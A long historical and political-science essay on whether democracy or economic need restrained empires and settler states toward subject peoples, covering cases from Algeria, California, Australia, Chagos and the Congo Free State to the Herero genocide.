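The dictatorship made concessions too. After the Angolan revolt of 1961, it abolished the law that had given most Africans an inferior legal status, and it ended compulsory cotton growing. It was trying to win over Africans, and Ghana had complained about Portuguese forced labour to the International Labour Organization. Portuguese voters had not forced these changes. Although the regime was bombing some of its African subjects, it badly needed others as soldiers, and by the early 1970s about half of its troops in Africa were locally recruited.

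On 25 April 1974 army officers tired of the wars overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. The new rulers recognised Guinea-Bissau that September and agreed to independence for Mozambique. In January 1975 they set a date for Angola's independence. The dictatorship had been an obstacle to withdrawal, but the new leaders made the main decisions before Portugal held a free election in April 1975. Portugal's soldiers had ended the wars by refusing to keep fighting, and their refusal owed much to thirteen years of African resistance.

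### France in Algeria

The Algerian war is strong evidence against the idea that democracy makes an empire give up its colonies peacefully. France had universal suffrage, competitive elections and newspapers that criticised the government. Between 1954 and 1962 it sent hundreds of thousands of conscripts to fight the Algerian nationalists, and its forces tortured prisoners and forcibly moved about two million villagers. Historians commonly estimate that several hundred thousand Algerians died.

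The first election in which voters could change the policy had little effect on it. The socialist Guy Mollet campaigned for peace in Algeria in the January 1956 election and became prime minister. In February, settlers in Algiers pelted him with tomatoes, and he abandoned his choice of a liberal governor. In March, parliament gave his government special powers in Algeria by 455 votes to 76. That month, his government also recognised the independence of neighbouring Morocco and Tunisia.

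The difference had much to do with who counted as part of French democracy. Algeria was legally part of France, and its million or so settlers had long elected members of the French parliament. A 1947 law let nearly nine million Muslims and the far smaller settler electorate each choose half of the Algerian assembly, and officials rigged the Muslims' elections. Elected politicians were therefore accountable for Algeria mainly to people who wanted to keep it. British settlers in Kenya had influential friends in London but elected nobody to the British parliament.

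In May 1958, settlers and army officers in Algiers revolted because they feared that Paris would negotiate, and the crisis brought Charles de Gaulle back to power. His new constitution strengthened the president and weakened parliament. He then moved gradually towards withdrawal. In April 1961 he survived an attempted coup by four generals, whom many conscripts refused to follow. This fits Spruyt's argument much better than Goldsmith and He's, since France was able to leave after its executive became less constrained.

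Still, de Gaulle consulted the voters. About three-quarters of voters in a January 1961 referendum approved self-determination for Algeria, and in April 1962 about nine in ten voters in metropolitan France approved the peace agreement. Voters were willing to accept a withdrawal that parliament had been unable to deliver. Their reasons are less clear. They may have objected to what the army was doing to Algerians or simply wanted their sons home.

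Falling economic value does not explain the decision well either. Companies had found large oil reserves in the Sahara in 1956, and France negotiated to keep its oil interests and its nuclear test sites there. Algeria was still worth something, but less than the war was costing France.

In 1958 Algerian Muslims, including women, gained the vote on the same terms as settlers. If de Gaulle had kept Algeria as part of France, he would have had to accept nine million of them as permanent fellow citizens. According to Alain Peyrefitte, later one of his ministers, de Gaulle said in 1959 that his village of Colombey-les-Deux-Églises, named for its two churches, would become Colombey of the Two Mosques if Algeria stayed French. Peyrefitte published the remark in 1994, so the wording is uncertain. If he remembered it correctly, France let Algeria go partly because its president did not want Algerians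 to share in French democracy.

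## How democracies treated peoples they did not need

California and south-eastern Australia come closest to showing how a democracy treats people it does not need, because newcomers there soon outnumbered the inhabitants and did most of the work themselves. In Algeria, by contrast, Muslims always outnumbered French settlers, whose farms relied on Muslim labour. Settler colonies carried the highest risk of civilian victimization in MacDonald's study, and his figures exclude most frontier killing because it happened in raids too small to count as wars.

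### Settlers and the governments above them

The sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that settler democracies were in some contexts more murderous than authoritarian colonial governments, and that the killing got worse as settlers gained control of colonial institutions. He calls this the most direct relationship he found between democracy and mass murder.

In Mann's explanation, settlers wanted the natives gone where they took almost all the fertile land and could not make them work effectively as slaves. The settlers also believed in rule by the people, so they had to decide who the people were, and they left the natives out. A king who ruled over many ranks of subjects had less need to draw that line. The settlers were also so much stronger than the natives that they could remove them at little risk. In his chapter on the Americas, *Genocidal Democracies in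 the New World*, Mann calls the liberal states of Europe "dual" because they were tolerant at home and committed terrible atrocities in their colonies.

Mann (2000) claimed in *Democracy and Ethnic War* that crowns, governors and churches tended to treat natives more mildly than settlers did. He noted that most Indians sided with Britain in the American War of Independence. He also thought that deliberate bursts of genocide were probably more common among British and Dutch settlers than among Spanish and Portuguese settlers, who had less self-government.

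But the undemocratic authorities often had a use for native peoples. The conquerors of Mexico faced a highly organised society and, as a review of Mann's book in New Left Review points out, needed local allies to control its resources. Spanish missionaries in California wanted converts and put them to work in the fields. British officials in North America wanted Indian allies and furs, and did not want to pay for frontier wars. Some of the mildness that Mann attributes to a lack of democracy may therefore have come from material dependence.

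### Land or labour

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies where the colonisers wanted labour from those where they wanted land. *The World Turned Outside In* (Davies, 2023) explains that Wolfe thought natives were superfluous to the economy in the second kind. They could not win anything by refusing to work, because nobody depended on their labour. Wolfe concluded in 1999 that their only practical weapon was ideology, meaning an appeal to what the settlers believed.

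If Wolfe is right, these colonies are a severe test of liberal norms, because nothing else protected the Indigenous peoples. In the model of what a ruler will concede, V is zero. It may even be negative, since people who occupy land that voters want are an obstacle to a government that wants to please those voters.

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe called the settlers' aim the "logic of elimination", which he said had sometimes led to genocide but was distinct from it. It also covered assimilation, so a government that massacred people and a government that tried to absorb them could both be following it. So broad a concept may be reasonable for studying whether a native society survives, but it does not help much in explaining restraint, because the difference between those two governments is what needs explaining.

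Davies objects that the model does not fit even Australia, where Wolfe developed it. Cattle stations in the north relied on Aboriginal stockmen well into the twentieth century, which is one reason to agree.

### Laitin's objections

The political scientist David Laitin used counter-examples to reject two of Mann's claims, that democracy and murderous ethnic cleansing go together and that modern states' killing is worse than what came before. New Left Review notes that none of the classic genocides (of the Armenians, the Jews and the Tutsis) took place under a democracy. Undemocratic empires provide further counter-examples. In the 1860s the Russian tsar's armies drove the Circassians out of the Caucasus, and in the 1750s Qing China destroyed most of the Dzungar people of Central Asia. Conversi (2006), in *Demo-skepticism and genocide*, treats the phrase "dark side of democracy" as controversial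 among scholars who otherwise agree that genocide is linked to modernity.

Mann had already conceded some of this. He wrote that stable democracies are less likely than other regimes to commit murderous cleansing, and that there is no simple overall relationship between democracy and ethnic cleansing in the world today. He even cited a study of civil wars by Laitin and James Fearon as confirmation.

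These examples do not refute his narrower claim about settlers, because an autocracy can also kill people whose land it wants. A better test is whether settlers behaved worse when they governed themselves than when a distant government ruled them.

Calling California a democracy in 1850 is also questionable, because Indians may well have outnumbered settlers and almost no Indians could vote. A defender of democracy can fairly say that this was minority rule by white men, and that the remedy was to let everyone vote. That defence works for California, but it does not help subject peoples in general, who by definition have no equal share in the government that rules them.

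### California, 1846 to 1873

The United States seized California from Mexico in 1846. Gold was discovered there in January 1848, and the non-Indian population grew from perhaps 14,000 that year to 380,000 in 1860.

The historian Benjamin Madley made the most careful count of the killing in *An American Genocide* (2016). He estimated that the Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. He then searched newspapers, diaries and official records for individual killings, and found that non-Indians had killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Indians between 1846 and 1873. His rounded minimum figures for each group of killers are as follows.

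| Who did the killing | Indians killed, at least | Share of the total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilantes and other private persons | 6,460 | 68 |
| The US Army and its auxiliaries | 1,680 | 18 |
| State militia expeditions | 1,340 | 14 |

The killings Madley documented equal 8 to 13 percent of the fall in population. Disease, hunger, forced labour and a collapse in births account for the rest. Violence contributed to these causes too. Families who fled raids lost their winter food, and hunger made people more likely to die of disease. The small share of direct killings therefore does not show that most of the dead would have died without the violence.

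Madley's count is more than double the figure of about 4,500 that the demographer Sherburne Cook reached in the 1940s. Some historians, including Gary Clayton Anderson, prefer to call what happened ethnic cleansing. Who paid for it matters more to the present question than the label.

California's governors authorised 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, and the legislature passed three bills to raise up to $1.51 million for them. Congress later repaid the state for much of the cost. The militia did the least killing of the three groups, but Madley argues that its expeditions encouraged the vigilantes by showing that the state would reward Indian killers rather than punish them.

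Mann's account of California needs some corrections. He says the Indian population fell by 80 percent in the twelve years to 1860, and compares this with the rate at which the Nazis killed Europe's Jews. Madley's figures show the same fall over twenty-four years. The comparison is misleading in any case, because Mann himself attributes only about a tenth of the Californian losses to deliberate killing. Mann also quotes Governor Peter Burnett's statement in 1851 that a war of extermination would continue until the Indians were extinct. He leaves out the end of the sentence, where Burnett said that this "must be expected". Burnett then expressed regret. He was predicting extermination rather than ordering it, but this was still an appalling thing for a governor to tell a legislature that was paying for the expeditions.

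Mann says the killing escalated when California passed from the Spanish crown to American settlers, but Mexico governed it in between, from 1821, and broke up the missions in the 1830s. The change of government in the 1840s also nearly coincided with the gold rush, and a royal governor might not have controlled 380,000 newcomers either.

California does show that exposure was not enough. Local newspapers reported massacres openly, sometimes with approval. In February 1860 settlers killed Wiyot people, most of them women and children, on an island near Eureka. Nobody stood trial for the massacre, and the writer Bret Harte soon had to leave town after condemning it in a local paper. The same year, most members of a legislative committee on killings in Mendocino County refused to call them a war because the victims had not resisted. The legislature then paid the militia company involved.

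Politicians farther away did little better. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents negotiated eighteen treaties that would have set aside about 7.5 million acres for California's Indians. California's politicians objected, and the U.S. Senate rejected them all. The senators answered to voters, and settlers were the voters who cared most about this land.

### Forced labour in California

California's Indians are only a partial example of a people nobody needed. In the summer of 1848 the military governor reported that more than half of the roughly 4,000 men digging for gold were Indians, many of them working for ranchers. Tens of thousands of other miners arrived the next year and resented competitors who used cheap Indian labour. Some of these miners attacked the Indians and drove them from the diggings. This fits the dependence explanation quite well, since the Indians became less safe once other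 people could do the work.

But Californians still wanted Indian workers, especially on farms in the south. A state law of April 1850, which Mann wrongly places in the constitution, let whites obtain custody of Indian children and let officials hire out Indians convicted of vagrancy. An 1860 amendment extended indenture to many adults. Kidnappers raided villages for children to sell, and sometimes killed the parents. The legislature repealed the indenture provisions in 1863, during the Civil War.

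By some estimates, these laws forced 10,000 or more Indians to work. Madley reports that the number of Indians in Los Angeles, where they picked grapes and did domestic work, fell from 3,693 in 1850 to 219 in 1870. Their usefulness does not seem to have saved many of them. The clearest evidence about people who were not needed comes from the mining and ranching districts of the north, where massacres were most common, though even there some Indians had value as captives.

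The courts also gave Indians very little protection. California barred them from testifying against a white person, so a settler who committed a crime against them was unlikely to be convicted unless there were white witnesses.

### Australia under governors from London

Until the 1850s, governors appointed by London ran the Australian colonies, alongside councils that were at most partly elected. If Mann is right, the frontier should have been less violent in that period than it was afterward.

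Tasmania is a serious problem for his argument because the settlers there had no elected parliament in the 1820s, when sheep farmers spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Colonists killed perhaps 600 or more Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists. The authorities then exiled most of the survivors, around 200 people, to an island in Bass Strait. The colonial secretary in London, Sir George Murray, warned in 1830 that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. His letter took months to arrive, too late to help most of them.

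A governor could sometimes punish settlers for killing Aboriginal people when it is hard to imagine an elected premier doing so. In June 1838, stockmen at Myall Creek in New South Wales murdered about 28 Aboriginal people, mostly women, children and old men. Governor George Gipps had eleven of the men prosecuted. A jury acquitted them, but the attorney-general put some of them on trial again, and seven were hanged despite a campaign by landowners and much of the Sydney press.

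Yet Myall Creek was exceptional because white witnesses came forward. Aboriginal people could not normally testify, because the courts did not accept an oath from a non-Christian. In 1843 the British parliament allowed colonies to accept unsworn evidence, but the New South Wales legislature refused to do so in 1844 and again in 1849.

### The 1837 committee

British concern peaked with the Select Committee on Aborigines, which the Commons appointed in 1835 under the abolitionist Thomas Buxton. The committee took evidence about southern Africa, North America, Australia and the Pacific, and reported in 1837 that British settlement had been a disaster for most of the people it reached. It said that these peoples had an "incontrovertible right" to their own soil. It also recommended that the Crown and its governors keep the duty of protecting them and not entrust it to colonial legislatures,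 which is the same argument about settlers that Mann made more than a century and a half later.

The committee was influential partly because the abolitionists were at their strongest. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, was an evangelical who agreed with them and had already ordered the return of land that a governor had seized from the Xhosa in southern Africa. London appointed protectors of Aborigines in what is now Victoria. The committee's ideas also influenced the instructions for Britain's 1840 treaty with the Maori, although the Maori were well armed and Britain had few troops in New Zealand.

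It achieved little in Australia, where five protectors with few staff and no power to stop settlement had to cover a territory the size of Great Britain. The government abolished their posts in 1849. Parliament had ended slavery by changing the law, but to protect Aboriginal people it would have had to police thousands of scattered sheep runs or keep settlers off the land altogether. British mills wanted the wool, British families wanted to emigrate, and nobody organised petitions with a million signatures to stop them.

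Buxton lost his seat in the election of 1837, which cannot have helped.

### After the settlers took over

Most of the Australian colonies gained self-government between 1855 and 1860. *Settler Economies in World History* quotes the historians Caroline Elkins and Susan Pedersen, who describe such states as "born of a dual defeat" of indigenous peoples and imperial metropoles.

Queensland, which became a separate colony in 1859, had the worst record. Its government ran the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers from distant districts under white officers. The force's reports used the word "dispersal" for attacks that often ended in massacre. A parliamentary committee examined the force in 1861 and recommended keeping it. One officer, Frederick Wheeler, was charged in 1876 with murdering an Aboriginal man, but he fled while on bail.

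Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimate that frontier violence in Queensland killed more than 60,000 Aboriginal people. They extrapolated from a small number of surviving police records, so the true figure could be very different. Lyndall Ryan's team at the University of Newcastle counted only massacres for which they found good evidence, and found more than 10,000 Aboriginal deaths across Australia between 1788 and 1930.

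So Mann has some support, but it is weaker than it looks. New South Wales had created the Native Police in 1848, while London was still in charge. Queensland also had a large Aboriginal population, and its settlers had better guns than settlers in Tasmania had in the 1820s. These differences would probably have made the conquest of Queensland bloody under any government.

British officials plainly thought London's control over settlers mattered. When Queensland tried to annex part of New Guinea in 1883, London refused to recognise the annexation, and the colonial governor Arthur Gordon warned the prime minister that Queenslanders regarded natives as vermin. In 1890 London gave Western Australia self-government but kept a board meant to protect Aboriginal people under the governor's control, with a guaranteed share of the colony's revenue. The settlers campaigned against the board and got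 rid of it in 1897. Meanwhile, police had been killing Aboriginal people in the Kimberley region, where the board had little practical power.

Oversight from London occasionally restrained this violence. It led to the hanging of seven murderers and kept a colony from expanding overseas. But it did not stop settlers from taking land in Australia, which caused most of the violence, and London gave up its powers when the settlers insisted.

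### Chagos and Bikini

Fewer voters wanted frontier land in the twentieth century. In *Settling for Less*, the political scientist Lachlan McNamee challenges Wolfe and argues that economic development makes it harder for states to find willing settlers (reviewed in Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail*). But governments still sometimes wanted land for themselves.

In 1946 the United States Navy wanted to test nuclear weapons at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. It had taken the islands from Japan in the war. A naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants to leave temporarily for the good of mankind, and the navy filmed the occasion for newsreels. It moved them to Rongerik, an atoll with too little food, where they nearly starved. They later settled on Kili, which has no lagoon to fish in. American forces had exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini by 1958. Some families went home in the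 early 1970s, after the president promised that it was safe, and had to leave again in 1978 because they were absorbing dangerous amounts of radioactive caesium.

Britain was more secretive about the Chagos islands in the Indian Ocean. In 1965 it detached them from Mauritius, then a British colony, so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In return the Americans secretly waived $14 million in charges for Britain's Polaris missiles. Between 1968 and 1973 British officials removed the whole population, usually estimated at 1,500 to 2,000 people. They barred islanders who had gone to Mauritius from returning, ran down supplies, and shipped the rest away. Many ended up in slums in Mauritius.

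The Chagossians had worked on coconut plantations, which the British government bought and closed. The base later needed civilian workers, but contractors brought in Filipinos and others. Officials planned to describe the islanders as temporary contract labourers so that Britain would not have to report on them to the United Nations. Like the colonial officers who called massacres battles, they evidently thought the truth would cause trouble. The authorities at Bikini hid much less, but the islanders there still lost their home.

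Neither government deliberately killed anyone, which is a real difference from Queensland. Changed norms may explain this, but killing may also have been unnecessary because a group of 167 people could be removed by ship.

### What courts and parliaments did later

In 1972 Britain paid £650,000 to resettle the Chagossians, but the money reached them only years later. It paid a further £4 million in 1982. In 2000 the High Court in London ruled that the ban on living in the islands was unlawful. The government accepted the ruling at first, but in 2004 it restored the ban by royal order, without a vote in Parliament. Two courts ruled against the government, but in 2008 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the ban by three votes to two.

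International pressure achieved more. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should give up the Chagos Islands. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over them. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years and pay an average of £101 million a year. Mauritius could resettle the other islands, but not Diego Garcia, where many of the Chagossians came from. Some Chagossians complained that the two governments had negotiated without them.

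The treaty takes effect only after both countries ratify it, and until then the islands remain under British administration. At the start of 2026 the necessary bill was still before the British parliament. That January, President Trump called the deal an act of "great stupidity", though his government had earlier welcomed it. The islanders' return still depends on what Britain and the United States want from the base.

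The Bikinians received trust funds from Congress. In 2001, a tribunal set up by the United States and the Marshall Islands awarded them $563 million, but it had almost no money left to pay them. American courts dismissed their claim for the rest, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Accountability produced compensation for both peoples, but slowly, and it never forced either government to give up land it still wanted.

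### Islands that democracies subsidise

Some democracies treat small and economically unimportant peoples well. New Zealand pays for much of the government of Tokelau, a group of three Pacific atolls whose people, about 1,500 in number, are New Zealand citizens. It also offered them self-government in free association, which would have kept their citizenship and continued its support. They voted on the offer in 2006 and 2007. A majority favored it both times but fell short of the required two-thirds, by sixteen votes in 2007.

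St Helena, in the South Atlantic, has about 4,400 people and an elected council under a British governor. Britain gives it around £30 million a year in aid. It also spent some £285 million, or about £65,000 per resident, on an airport that opened in 2016.

A ruler who cared only about gain would not do this. Prestige and a wish to avoid criticism at the United Nations may be part of the reason, but a purely material motive is hard to see, and the islanders' labour is certainly not one. These places are therefore evidence that norms can protect people who have nothing to offer.

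These cases are weak evidence because the aid is a tiny expense for the countries that pay it. Annual aid to St Helena is about 0.003 percent of British public spending. Also, nobody in Britain or New Zealand wants the islands for anything that would require the islanders to leave.

Tristan da Cunha, a dependency of St Helena, makes a good comparison with Chagos. When a volcano erupted there in 1961, Britain evacuated all 264 or so inhabitants to England. Officials would have preferred them to stay in England, but the islanders voted by 148 to 5 to go home, and in 1963 the government took most of them back. Within five years Britain was emptying the Chagos islands. Britain did not need the labour of either people, but the Americans wanted Diego Garcia for a base, while nobody wanted Tristan. The Tristan islanders were also mostly of European descent and had become popular in the British press,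 so prejudice and publicity, and not only the base, could explain the difference in treatment.

The Falklands War is the strongest counterexample to the claim that democracies were kind to peoples they did not need only when it was easy. Britain lost 255 servicemen in 1982 recovering the islands from Argentina on behalf of about 1,800 people. But the islanders were of British descent and had an active lobby in Parliament, and Margaret Thatcher's government was also defending its own authority against an invasion.

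British citizenship law shows how a democracy acted when generosity might have led to large-scale immigration. An act of 1981 confirmed that most people in Britain's remaining colonies, including St Helena, had no right to live in Britain. More than three million people in Hong Kong held the same status, and ministers did not want to let them settle in Britain. Parliament gave full citizenship to the people of almost all the remaining territories in 2002, five years after Britain had handed Hong Kong to China, and by then only about 200,000 people stood to benefit.

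## Whether being needed protected people or exposed them to force

The Chagossians were easy to remove partly because Britain had no use for their labour. People whose labour an empire wanted had less reason to fear removal, but they risked being stopped by force from leaving or asking for more pay, because force is often cheaper than wages.

### When force pays

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal worse for a worker, including armed guards, confiscated papers and courts that favour the employer. The employer decides how much to spend and offers terms. A worker who refuses gets what he could have had elsewhere, minus the harm the employer does to him before he gets away. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work, and the job is more likely to succeed the harder he works.

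Let ū be what the worker could get elsewhere, g the harm he suffers if he refuses, and a the probability that the job succeeds. Let c(a) be what the effort costs him, and c′(a) the rate at which that cost rises. The employer pays only for success, and the lowest payment that will get the effort he wants is

w = ū − g + c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a)

Each extra unit of guns, g, reduces this payment by one unit. The employer pays only when the job succeeds, which happens with probability a, so each extra unit saves him a on average. He therefore buys guns until one more unit would cost him a. In an invented example, suppose g units cost g²/20, so the next unit costs about g/10. An employer who wants the job to succeed half the time will buy 5 units, and one who wants it to succeed 80 percent of the time will buy 8.

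So employers who gain more from hard work use more force, and a coerced worker is better off with an unproductive employer. This reverses part of the bargaining model, in which a more valuable person could win a larger concession, because this employer can spend money on making refusal worse. A high ū, meaning that the worker has somewhere better to go, protects the worker by making effort more expensive to buy. The employer then settles for less effort and uses less force.

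Economists had long disagreed about whether a shortage of workers leads to more force or less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that it can do either. When workers are scarce, output falls and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and force becomes more profitable. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. Force increases if the effect of higher prices is larger than the effect of better alternatives for workers.

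They suggest that this explains why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew in eastern Europe when population fell there later. Western towns competed for workers. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted the landlords' grain. This reading is plausible, but they did not test it with data.

The model also explains why escape was difficult in a region where everybody used force. Running away was worth less to a worker because another armed employer might capture him.

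### Work that force is bad at getting

An overseer with a whip can make people dig faster, but he has a harder time making them careful. Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* bases a theory of slavery on this difference between work that mainly takes effort and work that takes care. Some galleys, for example, used free crews because the best oar arrangement needed skilled rowers.

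Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another reason why force is poorly suited to skilled work. A coerced worker who becomes more useful to his employer can expect more force, so he has a reason not to learn the job well and would do better to learn skills he could live on elsewhere. Blattman (2010) makes a similar argument about rebel armies in *the economics of child soldiering*. He argues that able recruits have good alternatives and will run away if a commander coerces them, so threats work only on people with fewer choices.

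Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model differs from what happened in the Congo in two ways: nobody dies in the model, and the employer who decides how much force to use also pays for the guns.

### Rubber and hostages in the Congo Free State

In 1885 the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. The colony was short of money until the pneumatic tyre started a rubber boom in the 1890s. Leopold claimed the forests for the state and leased large parts of them to companies in which he had a stake. The two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, got their concessions in 1892.

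The conditions of the rubber trade strongly favoured force. The rubber came from wild vines, so gathering it took much labour but almost no capital or training. The companies had a monopoly, so gatherers could not sell to a better buyer. According to Lumen Learning's *The Rubber Industry*, many people rebelled or tried to move away, some to the French Congo. Companies held concessions there too.

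Lowes and Montero describe how the system worked in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*. A European agent counted the adult men in each village and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. In one area, men spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest to meet it. Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited the sentries from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence against the villagers.

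Sentries could not watch a man searching for vines alone in the forest, but they could weigh what he brought back and hold his family in the meantime. If he missed his quota, they might flog him, imprison him, keep his relatives until he made up the shortfall, or kill him. Soldiers had to present a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it.

The companies needed village chiefs to enforce the quotas, but they did not bargain with them as Robinson's theory would suggest. They imprisoned 44 chiefs around a single post in July 1902. Chiefs had very little leverage because the companies could replace them. The companies killed chiefs who would not cooperate and brought in outsiders, and some armed sentries began to settle disputes as chiefs had done.

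These methods seem to have had lasting effects. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside and just outside the old boundaries, which followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored. Those inside now have less education, less wealth and worse health. In a survey of 520 people in a town on the boundary, those with ancestors from inside were 35 percentage points less likely to say that their home village elected its chief.

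### Why the need for gatherers did not keep them alive

Leopold and his companies needed the Congolese as much as any empire needed its subjects, so Congolese deaths are a serious problem for the claim that dependence restrains empires. Part of the answer is that the agents who gave the orders did not bear the loss if a district was ruined. They earned bonuses on the rubber they delivered and usually went home after a few years. Killing one man could also increase deliveries if it frightened fifty others into meeting their quotas.

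Hunger and disease, rather than deliberate killing, probably caused most of the deaths. Men in the forest could not tend their fields, and sentries took the livestock. The resulting hunger made people more vulnerable to disease, especially sleeping sickness, which was then spreading.

The need for rubber does not explain all of the violence in the Congo Free State. In *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, Roes (2010) argues that historians have concentrated too much on Leopold's character and motives. The Free State conquered much of its territory with poorly supplied armies that lived by plunder, and it copied methods from the slave and ivory traders who were already fighting over the region.

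Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo. The usual estimate is 10 million, or half the population, between 1880 and 1920, which includes twelve years of Belgian rule. According to LitCharts' *King Leopold's Ghost*, a guide to Adam Hochschild's popular history, some Belgian officials estimated in 1919 that the population had fallen by half since colonisation began. Counts in the 1920s found about 10 million people, which would mean an original population of 20 million. If there had been only 15 million, the loss would be 5 million, and no census from the 1880s exists to show which is right. The loss was certainly enormous, but not all of it was people killed for rubber. The figure also includes deaths in places that produced little rubber, and children who were never born because birth rates fell.

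### The campaign and the annexation

Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed in the late 1890s that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and returned with little except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber. In 1903 the House of Commons took up the issue, and Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled upriver to collect testimony. The government published his report in 1904. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association the same year, and missionaries supplied it with evidence and photographs. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, which largely confirmed Casement's findings in 1905.

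The campaign against Leopold's rule in the Congo began partly from commercial self-interest. Roes traces its core to European traders who protested because Leopold's monopolies had shut them out of the rubber districts. Their interest in free trade happened to coincide with the Congolese people's interest in ending a labor system that was killing them.

Belgium's parliament voted to annex the Congo in August 1908 and took over that November. The new colonial law forbade anyone to force Africans to work for private companies, and from 1910 the government opened the rubber districts to free trade in stages. The economy still depended on African labour, but a parliament now supervised the colony. The hostage-taking and mutilation of the rubber years did not return on anything like the same scale.

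Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, found from colonial documents that attempts at reform had been ineffective and that Abir had run out of rubber, although the outcome looks like a success for accountability. Abir demanded more rubber every year, so gatherers stripped the forest. As the exhausted areas merged, production collapsed and Abir lost control of its territory. The system had broken down by 1906, when serious debate in Europe was only beginning. Both companies left that year, two years before the annexation.

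The rubber vines were easily damaged. The companies had used force to make people work hard, but it had not made them take the care needed to keep the vines alive. In terms of the labour-coercion model, the same effort now produced less rubber, so force was no longer profitable.

Harms's timing is hard to dispute for Abir, and his findings on other companies suggest that they followed the same pattern. His explanation covers less of what came later, because a government that still wants revenue can force people to produce another resource when one runs out. Plantation rubber from Asia brought prices down after 1910, too late to explain either the companies' departure or the annexation, although it made a return to wild rubber less tempting. Reform probably did less to end the old rubber system than to prevent a similar one from replacing it.

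### Forced labour under parliaments

Reform did not end forced labour. Under Belgian rule, officials made villagers grow cotton and other cash crops, and they conscripted labour in both world wars. The legal limit on forced labour rose to 120 days a year during the second. The colonial army also kept taking recruits by force. In 1931 the Pende people rebelled in a region where officials helped a palm-oil company recruit workers, and soldiers killed several hundred Pende.

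In an earlier draft of their study, Lowes and Montero describe forced labour as nearly universal in colonial Africa. That includes the colonies of democracies such as France, which had universal male suffrage when it built a railway from Brazzaville to the Atlantic between 1921 and 1934. France conscripted most of the workers, and at least 15,000 workers died, by the usual estimates.

Governments could defend forced labour much more easily than cutting off hands. They could call it a labour tax or a way of teaching people to work hard, and most European voters had no reason to object to cheap cotton. In 1930 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention against forced labour, with exceptions. The French parliament abolished it in the colonies only in April 1946, on a proposal by Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, one of the first Africans elected to that parliament after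 colonial representation was widened following the war. A few colonial deputies had secured abolition within months, after decades of oversight by French voters had failed to do so, although the war had also weakened the case for keeping forced labour.

### The Herero, the Nama and the need for workers

The Herero of German South West Africa revolted in January 1904, after years of losing cattle and land to German traders and settlers, and killed more than a hundred Germans. Governor Leutwein opposed destroying them on economic grounds, but he did not argue for their freedom. He told Berlin it would be enough to make them "politically dead", by which he meant disarming them and confining them to reserves.

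In 1904 the German government took military command in South West Africa away from Governor Theodor Leutwein and gave it to General Lothar von Trotha. In August Trotha tried to surround the Herero at the Waterberg plateau, but most of them escaped into the desert to the east. His troops then cut them off from the waterholes. On 2 October he ordered soldiers to shoot every Herero man and drive the women and children back into the desert.

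The Kaiser heard other objections besides Chancellor Bülow's humanitarian and economic ones. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff, agreed with Trotha's aim of destroying the Herero or driving them out. But he told Bülow in November that Trotha lacked the means to do it, so Germany would have to persuade them to surrender. Mann gives much of the credit for stopping the slaughter to pressure from the Rhenish Missionary Society. The Kaiser cancelled the order in December. If Schlieffen's argument persuaded him, he did so more because Trotha lacked the means to carry it out than out of restraint.

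The Nama, who lived farther south, had supplied the Germans with soldiers against the Herero. They rose in October 1904 under their leader Hendrik Witbooi, and the army sent its Nama prisoners to the camps too. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 percent, had died by March 1907. The colony badly wanted a railway in the south and was short of workers, yet two-thirds of the prisoners who worked on it between January 1906 and June 1907 died (1,359 of 2,014).

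The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the southern coast. The new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, closed it in April 1907, although he had the power to keep it open. Citing his conscience, he refused to let his officers do what he called hangmen's work.

Before the war, there were an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 Herero and about 20,000 Nama. A 1911 census found about 15,000 Herero and fewer than 10,000 Nama.

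The survivors lived under regulations of 1907 that made almost every African over seven wear a numbered badge. They could not own land or cattle without the governor's permission, and officials could punish anyone without a job as a vagrant. But so few workers were left that employers competed for them and hired each other's runaways. The labor shortage had given the government a reason to use more force and the workers other employers to turn to, the two effects in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

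### Who wanted the Herero gone

Mann blames the settlers, as he does in his account of California. He argues that they wanted to get rid of the Herero, provoked the uprising for that purpose, and pressured the governor and the government in Berlin into letting the army drive the Herero into the desert.

It is hard to believe that settlers plotted to provoke the rising, because fewer than 5,000 whites lived in the colony, many of them on isolated farms that the Herero attacked first. Some settlers did call for extermination, but the order of 2 October came from Trotha, who was not a settler. He complained in his journal about old residents who wanted to keep the Herero as labour, which suggests that the settlers were divided, since those who owned cattle needed herdsmen.

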